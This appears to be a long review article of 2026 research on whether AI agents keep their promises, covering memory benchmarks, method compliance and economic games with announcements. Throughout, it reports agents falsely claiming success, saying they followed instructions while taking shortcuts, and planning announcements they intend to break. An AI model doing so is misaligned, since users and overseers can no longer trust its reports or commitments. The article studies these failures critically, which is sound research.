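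A claim of success, like a verdict of "kept", needs a successful action in the log and, if the agent says that something now works, a later check of the result. Agents often skip that check. In *RUIBench* (2026), which had coding agents control robots, Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the tasks it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. They made most of these claims without taking another look. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received spotted 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Telling the agents which of their actions had failed reduced false claims only slightly.

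In four of the six unsupported *AgentSWE* reports about newly built agents, the builder said that the code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version had never run. A report with a correct verdict can still misstate other details. In one experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 verdicts that agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts.

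Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software showing a report to the user should link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and mark any outcome without one. "I've fixed the date parser" would then appear with either its test result or a warning.

Language models are getting better at this kind of checking. The model that judged claims for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich was far too lenient, but Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that did much better. It receives the report, the full record of the work and a list of common ways reports go wrong. On 419 reports, its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports averaged 93.06%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it had the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

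A user without access to the log can still test the parser directly, which is likely to take less time than discovering the fault later. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

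## Does the assistant remember a promise when it falls due?

An assistant that says "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor" must remember to do it dozens of tool calls later, without a reminder. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right time or occasion while busy with something else. They distinguish it from retrospective memory, which means recalling information on request. An assistant could correctly answer "What did you say about the date parser?" and still fail to fix the parser once the refactor is done.

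Memory helps only with promises the assistant is able to keep, and it can fail at four points. Suppose an assistant promises to fix a parser after it finishes refactoring the billing code. It may never store the promise anywhere that lasts. It may write the promise in a notes file but not look at the file when the refactor ends. It may remember at the wrong time and start on the parser while the billing code is half rewritten. Or it may fix the parser, find the old note a day later, and do the work again.

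What the assistant can remember depends on its context, the text that the scaffold gives the model each time it runs. In a short session, the promise is still there word for word. The context has a maximum size, so in a long session the scaffold may cut or summarise older messages, which can remove a promise made in passing. A new session normally starts without the old conversation, so remembering a promise like "I'll do it next time" depends on what the assistant or the scaffold saved. A notes file outlasts the session, but it helps only if the scaffold loads it or the model opens it.

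### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested prospective memory by adapting Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect memory. An agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to carry on. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. At breakfast the menu might include taking an antibiotic, which is due, and finishing an intake form, which isn't due yet.

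Of the 83 tasks, 57 depend on an event and 26 on a time. Some events appear in the scene itself, while others appear only in channels such as email or a shipment tracker, which the agent must decide to check. The agent must also ask for the time. Seven tasks are announced on one day and are due on a later day, and 11 updates cancel, replace or reschedule a task.

The main score is again F1, here worked out from the actions the agent chose when they were due (hits), the actions it chose when they weren't due (false alarms) and the due actions it didn't choose (misses):

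F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose ten actions fall due during the week.

| What the agent does | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does eight on time and forgets two | 8 | 0 | 2 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| Does eight on time and two a step late | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Does all ten on time, plus ten that weren't due | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

F1 counts a late action as both a miss when it was due and a false alarm when the agent acted. An agent that sends a reminder late can therefore score lower than one that never sends it, although most users would rather have a late reminder than none. So F1 can't be used as a follow-through rate.

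Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. One was a plain agent, and another added a to-do list that the agent rewrote at every step. Three added a "heartbeat", a periodic nudge to check the channels. In one of these the agent could switch the heartbeat on itself, and in the other two it came automatically, every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. A sixth setup had a coordinator working with three helper agents. The last two rescored the helpers' suggestions by majority or unanimous vote, without new runs.

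The paper's abstract gives the best result as an F1 of 65.1%, for a GPT-5.4 agent. In the detailed results, however, 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup. The plain agents averaged 60.0%, and those with a to-do list averaged 62.8%. The optional heartbeat's lead depends heavily on one run, in which the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that increase, the optional heartbeat's average would have been 61.4%, below the to-do list's.

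The kind of cue mattered much more than the setup. These are the shares of tasks that agents with the optional heartbeat did on time.

| When the task was due | A comparable promise | Done on time |
|---|---|---|
| At a time, which the agent had to look up | "I'll send the summary at 4 pm" | 54.7% |
| After a change in a channel other than the clock | "I'll update the documentation once the build succeeds" | 10.0% |
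| On a later day than the instruction | "I'll fix the parser when the new files arrive tomorrow" | 50.0% |
| After an update had changed the task | "I'll do it at 3 pm instead" | 44.4% |

Plain agents rarely checked the clock or any other channel, doing so 106 times across eight runs of 80 steps each, or about once every six steps. More checking didn't solve the problem, as the helper agents made 1,661 checks and still did only 5.0% of the tasks that depended on channels other than the clock. The automatic 30-minute heartbeat raised that figure to 15.8%, but false alarms rose from 199 to 489.

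The to-do list produced the fewest false alarms (134), but agents using it did slightly fewer of the tasks held over from an earlier day (21 of 56) than the plain agents did (25). That gap could be chance. It could also come from the list's instructions, which allowed only five items and told the agent to keep the most urgent ones, so the agent would drop a promise for next week before more urgent items.

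PM-Bench is easier than real work in one respect. Its menu shows the agent its pending tasks at every step, so the agent mainly has to judge which are due. A coding agent that has just finished a refactor gets no menu listing "fix the date parser". The week is also a single fixed scenario, and stronger models have come out since.

### Knowing a fact and acting on it

A second test, *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has no menu. In each conversation, a user mentions something early on, talks about other matters, and then says something that ought to prompt a warning. In one, the user has put a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and the assistant should mention it when the user later says, "I've arrived." The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks, including some in which a programmer switches off a security check for debugging and later prepares to release the code.

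Two variations make the test harder to pass by luck. In one, the user adds an unrelated request to the final message. In the other, the danger has already passed, for example because the user has switched the security check back on, and the assistant should not mention it. The ordinary conversations average 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and Zhang and colleagues padded some to 40,000.

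| Correct responses | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning needed | 62.9% | 98.2% | 92.6% |
| Warning needed, plus another request | 22.3% | 91.6% | 78.3% |
| No warning needed | 82.7% | 43.9% | 39.8% |

GPT-5.2 almost never missed a warning in short conversations, but it also gave warnings in more than half the cases where it should not have. An assistant with the same tendency might well fix the parser after the programmer said to leave it alone.

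Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models had lost the information or merely failed to use it by asking directly, in the same conversations, "Where is the cello?" GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. The rate of its unprompted warnings fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. So a model can fail to keep a promise even when it could recall the relevant information if asked.

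Wording seems to be part of the reason. In tasks where the user has set a rule, the final message usually repeats words from the rule, and GPT-4o still succeeded about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. In three of the other categories, more than 94% of the final messages shared no meaningful word with the earlier statement. The date parser is like these, because the last step of the refactor might be renaming a billing function, which doesn't mention dates.

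The same gap limits memory tools that search past messages for text similar to the current one. GPT-4.1 got 60.0% of all the tasks right when given the whole conversation, and 41.4% to 53.2% with three tools that relied on such searches. A fourth tool, which keeps a few important facts in the prompt at all times, reached 62.3%. The equivalent for promises would be a short list included in the prompt on every run, whatever the task.

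Most of these tasks test whether an assistant spots a risk nobody asked it to watch for, which isn't the same as keeping a promise. In a comparison closer to a promise, Zhang and colleagues reworded the early message so that the user explicitly asked for a warning, without saying when it would be needed. On tasks like the cello one, GPT-4.1's score rose from 57.4% to 100%, and from 31.5% to 80.6% at 40,000 tokens. Adding another request to the final message lowered that 80.6% to 40.7%. An explicit request is much easier to act on than an implied one, but a long conversation and a competing request can still make an assistant miss it.

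Hard work in between has a similar effect. In another experiment, Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition maths problem before the warning was due. It gave the warning about 76% of the time when the problem took roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% when it took 50,000. Among the long attempts, it gave the warning more often after solving the problem (47.1%) than after getting it wrong (37.8%). If coding works the same way, an assistant is more likely to forget a promise made before a difficult refactor than one made before an easy one, and most likely to forget it if the refactor goes badly.

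### A memory built for intentions

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *PRO-MEMORY*, a memory system that stores intentions separately from ordinary facts. Each record holds a goal, whether it applies once or repeatedly, any condition for acting on it, and links to the messages it came from. For the date parser, the goal would be for it to read day-first dates, and the condition would be the end of the refactor.

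When something new happens, the system finds the intentions that the event might affect and rereads the messages linked to them. It then decides whether to act, wait, or look something up, or whether the goal has been met or withdrawn. This lets it distinguish pending intentions from ready ones. For example, if the parser comes up halfway through the refactor, the system would retrieve the promise but shouldn't act on it yet. After the agent carries out a one-time intention, the system deletes the record so that the agent doesn't repeat the action.

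In one PM-Bench example, the agent was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems retrieved the task whenever something related came up and proposed calling too early. One of them proposed the call again after an update had cancelled it. A third system, *PRO-MEMORY*, waited, then dropped the task when the cancellation arrived.

With GPT-4o, the system raised the PM-Bench F1 from 0.478 to 0.701. The share of tasks done on time rose from 39.5% to 59.3%, and false alarms fell from 19 to 5. Scores for two Claude models were higher (0.760 for Sonnet 4.5), but in those runs the system received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day, which the rival systems did not get. In repeated runs on three models, its average lead over the best rival was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without it.

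It isn't clear that better storage explains the gain. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, F1 fell by only about two points on each of the two Claude models they tried. That is surprising for a system meant to keep intentions, but it makes sense if PM-Bench's menu already supplies much of what the system would otherwise have to remember. Rereading the original messages mattered more for the smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which lost 8.5 points without the links to them.

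The deletion rule is also risky for promises. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that taking an action doesn't prove that the user's goal was met. If the agent sends an edit to the date parser and the edit fails, the record is deleted even though the parser is still broken. For coding work, it would be safer to keep the record until a test on a day-first date passes.

### Promises the assistant volunteers

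In all of these tests, the intentions come from the user or the scenario. The agent in PM-Bench is even told that it is taking a memory test. The promise "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor" is different because the programmer never asked for the fix. The assistant found the fault on its own and mentioned the fix in one sentence among many.

There are reasons to expect such promises to do worse. A user who asks for something is likely to ask again if it doesn't happen, but one who never asked may not notice. Memory systems may also miss what the assistant itself says. *PRO-MEMORY* looks for the user's instructions and needs, and requires each new intention to cite an incoming observation. Taken literally, that rule would leave out a promise that appears only in the assistant's reply.

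On the other hand, a volunteered promise is explicit, and explicit intentions did far better in TriggerBench. A coding agent also usually has only a few promises to track, not 83. And because it does the refactor itself, it doesn't have to check a hidden channel to detect when the refactor is over.

A direct comparison would be easy to set up by placing the same fault at the same point in the same session, then having the user ask for the later fix in half the runs and the assistant offer it in the other half. None of the three papers does this, so their percentages can't be taken as rates for promises the assistant volunteers, which could be higher or lower.

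Anthropic's *Project Vend* contains a real example of a volunteered promise that didn't last. In 2025, the company had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, setting prices and dealing with customers over the workplace chat. The model had a notes tool because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they were nearly all of the customers. After some discussion, the model announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

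The model may have forgotten its plan, as Anthropic lists memory among the model's main difficulties. It could also have remembered the plan and given in anyway. Customers kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful had made the model too ready to give people what they wanted. Finding out which happened would require checking whether the plan was in the model's notes or context when the next customer asked.

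### Temporary fixes and TODO notes

Programmers often mark unfinished work with a comment beginning with "TODO", and a coding agent can do the same. For example, it might make the parser accept one day-first format and add "TODO: handle the other formats". The comment stays in the code after the session ends, but the agent will see it only if it opens that file or searches for TODOs. The comment also doesn't specify who will do the work or when, so it is a promise only if the agent has said that it will come back.

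No study appears to have tracked how many of their own TODO notes agents deal with. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long such comments last in software projects generally, comparing projects built on language models, other machine-learning projects and ordinary software. Developers eventually removed about half of the comments (49% to 56%), and the median survival time was between 401 and 776 days, depending on the kind of project. A removed comment doesn't prove that anyone did the work, because a developer can delete the comment without doing it.

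Developers sometimes leave a TODO comment to check AI-written code later. *TODO* (2026), a study of comments that mention AI tools, quotes one that reads "TODO: AI Generated, please check the fields." In 22 of the 81 comments the study classified, developers blamed the AI for the problem they noted. These comments show that people postpone work on AI-written code, but not what agents do about their own TODOs.

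*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced faults in AI-written code, using 302,579 saved changes from 6,299 public projects. Automated checkers found problems that the changes had introduced, mostly in style and upkeep, such as code that silently ignores every error. Of the 464,900 problems the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

Age made little difference. Among problems less than three months old, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. Most problems probably disappear early, often because someone rewrites the code around them, and the rest stay. If developers were steadily working through the backlog, fewer of the old problems should remain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups come from different periods and different mixes of tools. Also, nobody had promised to fix these problems. Still, an agent that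 leaves a "temporary" fix in place can't count on someone else clearing it up later.

### One agent's count of its own promises

The only figures on how many deferred promises an agent kept over weeks come from the agent's own count. M-CARE's *Deferral Decay* (2026), written in the style of a medical case report, describes an agent called Hazel_OC that ran continuously for one user. The agent reported making 147 deferred promises in 30 days and never carrying out 60 of them (41%). It reported completing 52 within a day and 35 later, 23 of those 35 only after its user reminded it.

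M-CARE includes no log to check these figures against, and it lists the agent's model as unknown. A second tally, added a day later and also covering 30 days, counts 142 promises, 34% of them unkept, with no explanation of why it differs from the first.

Even if the 41% figure is accurate, it includes more than broken promises. The agent said that 23 of the 60 no longer served a purpose, for instance because the bug was already fixed or the project had changed direction. Excluding those leaves 37 of 124, or 30%.

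The only available comparison of promises kept within a session and across sessions comes from the second tally, which puts the rates at 94% and 31%. It is believable that the rate is lower across sessions. The agent also said it had written 89 TODO notes in its memory files and that 55 were still there, neither done nor cancelled, so it evidently had somewhere to store its promises but no routine for going back to them.

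The agent then began recording its promises in one checklist, which its scaffold loaded at the start of every session. It reported that completion across sessions rose from 31% to 79%, and overall completion from 66% to 93%. The 93% can't all be completed promises, because the same table shows that the agent explicitly cancelled 22%. Elsewhere in the report, 93% is the sum of 71% completed and 22% cancelled.

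## Do models break promises they could easily keep?

An assistant may agree to something it can do immediately, while the request is still in its context, and then do something else. A missing tool or a forgotten promise can't explain this kind of failure. Researchers have looked for it in two settings. In the first, a user asks for a particular method, the assistant agrees, and the log shows which method it used. In the second, models play games in which each player announces a move before choosing one.

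### Agreeing to read 50 files one at a time

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) uses an example to introduce a series of experiments on agreed methods. Suppose an auditor tells an assistant to open each of 50 files separately, without scripts or helper agents. The assistant says it will, then makes a single call that summarises all 50. Even if the summary is right, the assistant has broken its promise about the method.

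In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, which they could read one by one or pass together to a batch tool. Shin worded the request in four ways: a plain "check these files", an appeal to authority ("as a senior auditor"), a deadline the next day, and an explicit ban ("do NOT batch read"). Each model had ten sessions with each wording. The table gives the average share of files each model read individually.

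| Model | Ban on batch reading | Deadline | Senior auditor | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

With the plain request, no model read any file individually in the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method all ten times and took the shortcut each time. Across the six models, at least 90% of these sessions included a statement that the model was following the instructions. The rate of individual reading was also 0% in 45 sessions that varied the randomness of the models' output and in another 45 on medical, legal and educational tasks.

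### What the models had agreed to

It isn't clear whether the plain request specified a method. Shin doesn't print the full prompts and quotes this one only as "check these files", but elsewhere describes the task as "read each file individually". If the models saw both sentences, agreeing was a promise to read the files separately, and Claude broke it ten times. If they saw only "check these files", their reply of "Yes, I'll check these files" didn't commit them to a particular method, and using the batch tool was a reasonable way to keep their word.

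The results don't settle whether the plain prompt spelled out a method. Counting how often a model agreed to a method makes sense only if the prompt contained one, which suggests that it did. But the effect of the deadline is then hard to explain. A deadline should make a shortcut more attractive, yet Claude went from reading no files individually to reading all of them, and every other model read more as well. One possible explanation is that the deadline and auditor versions spelled out the method and the plain version did not. Claude's 0% in the plain version is therefore weak evidence of broken promises, even though it is consistent.

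The ban on batch reading is better evidence because it leaves no doubt about what the user wanted. Under the ban, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. Claude, which had the widest gap between words and actions under the plain request, complied fully. GPT-4o read none individually and Llama only 10%, so both disobeyed. The paper reports agreement only for the plain request, so it is unclear whether these two had agreed to the ban and then broken a promise. Oddly, the ban worked less well on GPT-4o than a deadline did, but with ten sessions per wording, that result needs repeating.

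Compliance also depended on where the instruction appeared. In a separate experiment, models complied 26% of the time when the method appeared only in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated it in several places. This suggests that some failures occurred because the instructions had little influence on the model, not because it had a fixed preference for the shortcut.

### Removing the shortcut, or objecting once

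When Shin also took the batch tool away from three of the models, the average share of files they read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%.

This shows that Claude and GPT-4o-mini could do the work, but not that they had become more faithful to a promise. Without the batch tool, reading the files individually was the obvious way left to check them, so a model that gave no weight to its promise would probably have done the same.

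Shin suggests that Llama scored low because training gave it a preference for delegating. But Llama no longer had a batch tool to delegate to, so it may simply have stopped before finishing the files. A small pilot study found a similar problem. After extra training on examples of correct behaviour, two small models chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole job.

How often models used the batch tool did not detectably depend on whether its results were accurate or misleading, so proven reliability evidently wasn't why they chose it.

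After a model had taken the shortcut under the plain request, a single message telling it to use the right method worked in all 30 sessions. This is encouraging for users, but it doesn't show whether the models had ignored an agreed method or had never been told which method to use. The user also has to notice the shortcut first, which usually means checking the log.

### Methods that leave something to show

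The same six models did much better with some methods than with others. The table gives average compliance for five kinds of task.

| What the model had to do | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% | 0–100% |
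| Read a file, report on it, then open the next | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

The masking task had no batch tool, so a convenient shortcut can't be the only reason for skipping steps. Shin attributes the pattern to training in which raters see only a model's text, much as Smyth and colleagues suggest for false reports. Under such training, reading files one at a time earns no extra reward, while recorded reasons make the answer look more thorough. Shin also argues formally that this training must produce a gap between what models say and what they do.

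The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because none of them changed a model's training to reward the method itself. A simpler explanation is that the model may just be producing what the user asked to see, which would lead to much the same pattern. An answer without reasons for the model's decisions visibly lacks something the user asked for, while an answer can look complete even if the model skipped the individual reading.

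Under either explanation, a user who wants a particular method can ask for something that each step produces. Asking for a report after each file raised compliance from 0% to at least 50% for every model except Llama. If an assistant promises to write a failing test before fixing the date parser, the programmer could ask to see the test fail before the fix begins. That doesn't guarantee the order, since a model can invent test output, but the programmer could check the log to see whether the test ran.

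All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are much more capable. The file-review test by Smyth and colleagues used newer models, but it specified only which files to review, not how to review them, so it doesn't show whether newer models keep to an agreed method.

### A fishing game with announced catches

In games, unlike in ordinary tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what a player gains or loses by breaking its word. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for announcements that are not binding and don't themselves change the payoffs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games with such announcements.

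In one game, three fishermen share a lake, and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, each keeps their catch. Suppose the model announces that it will catch two fish, and the other two fishermen each announce four. If the others do as they announced, the model's choices lead to these results.

| Model's catch | Total catch | What happens to the lake | Model's payoff |
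|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Survives | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | Survives | 1 |
| 2, as announced | 10 | Collapses | 0 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | Collapses | 0 |

If the model keeps its promise, everyone gets nothing. If it catches one fish instead, it gets one and the others keep four each. All three are better off, but the study still counts this as a broken promise.

In another round, GPT-5-nano said it would catch one fish, and the other players said they would catch none. It then caught five, which raised its payoff from one to five without endangering the lake. This also counts as a broken promise, and again the other players lost nothing.

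Breaking a promise hurts others in a game about sharing a restaurant bill. Each of five diners orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and brings $5 worth of enjoyment, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and brings $10 worth. They split the bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead (5 − 10/5). If one diner promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, while the others order the cheap dish, the bill rises from $10 to $16. That diner comes out $6.80 ahead (10 − 16/5), and the others only $1.80 each (5 − 16/5).

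### A deviation rate of 56.6%

Across all nine models and six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. This figure doesn't measure how often models break their own promises, because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. In the prompt, they told the model that it had publicly announced, for example, a catch of two fish, then asked how many it would actually catch. They also told it that its goal was to maximise its final payout.

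The scenarios cover every combination of the model's announcement and the other players' announcements, for groups of three, four and five players. They include announcements that no sensible player would make and some, like the two-fish announcement above, that would ruin everyone if kept. The overall rate weights the six games equally.

The table compares three of the models in the three-player games with a player that ignores its announcements. If each possible move is announced equally often, that player will deviate from its announcement in 50% of scenarios when there are two possible moves and in 83% (five out of six) when there are six. These rates are the same whether it picks the most profitable move or picks at random.

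| Game | Moves | Ignoring the announcement | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering for a task that someone must do | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Sharing a restaurant bill | 2 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Fishing | 6 | 83% | 83% | 52% | 42% |
| Paying into a shared pot | 6 | 83% | 83% | 42% | 0% |
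| Joint project limited by the lowest effort | 6 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 3% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% | 55% | 33% |

GPT-5-mini deviated from its announced action 66.7% of the time, exactly as often as a player whose announcements had no bearing on its choices. The average for all nine models was about ten points lower, so the announcements had some influence, but not much. Qwen3-30B was the most faithful, deviating 29.4% of the time over all group sizes. However, it usually stuck to its announced effort in the joint project even when changing it would have benefited everyone.

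In the bar game, announcing a move can also lead a model to make a different one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B did the opposite of what they had announced in every three-player scenario. They gained from this in half the scenarios and lost in the other half, so they can't simply have been pursuing gain.

Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. In the restaurant game, however, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B ordered the expensive dish in every scenario where they had announced the cheap one.

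Shi and colleagues also had a language model read the reasons that models gave for 20,428 deviations. In about half, the models did not mention their announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that models usually pursue the best payoff without reflecting on the promise, which is plausible for GPT-5-mini because it matched the benchmark. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered its announcement without mentioning it. Some models clearly did consider it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, caught five, and noted that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

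### Announcements the models wrote themselves

A follow-up by much of the same team, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own announcements. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would tell the others. It then made its announcement, saw the others' announcements, and chose its move. Afterwards, it saw the results and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

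For each model, the table shows the games in which it broke its announcements least and most often when all five agents ran on that model.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project) | 61.9% (volunteering) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project) | 96.7% (restaurant bill) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (fishing) | 98.6% (bar) |

The 0% deviation rate was Claude's and the 98.6% rate was Llama's, so no single model ranged quite from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, although the paper's abstract says the same model did. Each model's behavior still varied so much that any single figure for its honesty is hard to defend.

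Most of the broken announcements were planned in advance. Shi and colleagues compared each broken announcement with the agent's private plan, and in the games with the most deviation, the two differed in over 90% of cases. For example, an agent would plan to order the expensive dish, announce the cheap one, and then order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned. It usually announced what it intended to do, then changed its plan after hearing from the others.

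Transcripts rarely give such direct evidence of whether a speaker meant what it said. But the plan is text that the model generated, and it may not reflect what determined the move. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests to the agent that the two might differ. Agents without that prompt might plan fewer false announcements.

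How often a model breaks its announcements is a poor guide to whether the other agents were worse off. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke theirs at nearly the same rate (96.7% and 98.4%). The GPT agents ordered expensive dishes and each earned $2 a round. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, so the others did better than the announcements would have led them to expect, and each agent earned almost $3.

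Several models became more truthful with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, then 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% after that. But becoming more truthful didn't always mean treating the other players better. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, so their announcements had become reliable because they had stopped promising to order the cheap one. A coding assistant could improve its follow-through rate in the same way, by no longer offering to fix faults it notices.

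Agents that relied on the others' announcements did badly. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one. Llama did slightly worse (−$0.10) when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements.

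### Apologising and then doing it again

An assistant that has broken a promise often apologises, and a user may take the apology as a sign that the assistant will behave differently. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether behaviour changes after an apology. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10.

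The researchers told two agents running on the same model how the previous round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. The agents then saw each other's messages and chose their next moves. The table shows how often agents that had defected and then apologised went on to cooperate.

| Model | After defecting against a cooperating partner | After both had defected |
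|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there is no way to tell whether they would have cooperated less without apologising. Claude cooperated less often when it hadn't apologised (41% and 51%). After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated more often when it hadn't apologised (94%). It also regularly apologised when its partner alone had defected, and then cooperated only about 20% of the time. Because the agents chose whether to apologise, none of these differences shows that apologising changed what they did next.

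In a second experiment, an agent could take on some of its partner's penalty when it apologised. People tend to see an apology as more sincere when the person making it gives something up, but the agents that did this did not reliably cooperate afterwards. After defecting against a cooperating partner, Mistral took on some of the penalty in all 30 games and then cooperated in 18. Claude did so in 14 games and cooperated in only about a third of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 and Gemini in 8, and both then cooperated every time. The agents lost little by taking on the penalty, because this only changed the penalties they saw before a final move, after which the experiment ended.

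Some of the apologies also contained a promise. A Gemini agent wrote that it would choose Option B, the cooperative move, and did so. A Mistral agent wrote "Let's cooperate next round" and then defected. The Mistral message is closer to a proposal than a promise, although a partner could reasonably expect the agent to follow its own suggestion.

Some apparent breaches may have been confusion. One Claude agent suggested that both players "cooperate with OptionA", which was actually the move for defecting, and both then chose Option A. Whether the agent broke its promise depends on whether it had promised to play Option A or to cooperate. In another game, one Claude agent proposed Option B and the other Option A, and each then played the option the other had proposed, so they may have been trying to go along with each other. Ufeoshi and colleagues chose these exchanges as illustrations, so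 they don't show how common such cases are.

### From a game to a promised bug fix

The games rule out forgetting as a cause of broken promises more firmly than the coding studies do. In both studies by Shi and colleagues, the final prompt repeated the agent's announcement just before the agent chose its move. The agent could carry out any move on the list with equal effort. When an agent broke its word, something else in the situation influenced its choice more than the announcement did.

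The prompt often gave agents a reason to break their promises. Both studies told the agents to maximise their payoff, so an agent that kept a promise that lowered its payoff would have been disobeying its instructions. The rules described the announcements as statements of intent and did not penalise players for acting differently. Many people would bluff under those rules without being dishonest at work. *When Agents Lie* warns against using its rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems, and the same caution should apply to the 56.6% figure.

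A programmer who asks for a refactor gives the assistant no such reason to leave the date parser broken, because the fix helps the programmer and skipping it benefits no rival. Most unkept promises in coding are also omissions. A coding assistant can leave the parser alone without ever deciding to, whereas an agent in a game must choose a move.

The games do show that a model's announcement doesn't bind its later choices. The announcement is only one part of the context, and a competing instruction can easily outweigh it. This conflict can also arise in coding work, where an assistant may promise to run the full test suite before finishing while its operator has told it to keep computing costs down. The assistant would then have an incentive to skip a slow test run, much like the incentive to order the expensive dish. None of these experiments tests that case.

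Training could create a similar incentive even when the prompt contains none. Shin suggests that if models earned high ratings for answers that looked complete, they may have learned to take shortcuts that users never see. The behavior in the games and with the 50 files would then have a similar cause, but this is still a hypothesis in both cases.

The games are most relevant where agents act for different people, such as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. Each agent can then gain by misleading the other, and Llama's losses show that an agent can lose by believing the other's announcements. An assistant working for a single user is more likely to face a request that conflicts with its promise than a reward for breaking it. GPT-6.1 Sol faced such requests in the simulated company chat described earlier, and it usually complied even when the colleague had no authority to cancel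 the promise.

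## Does the wording of a promise show whether it will be kept?

When an assistant writes "I'll fix the date parser after the refactor", the programmer has little besides the wording to judge the promise by until the refactor ends. "I will definitely fix the date parser" deserves more trust than "I'll try to get to the date parser" only if assistants word the promises they keep differently from the ones they break.

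### When wording counts as evidence

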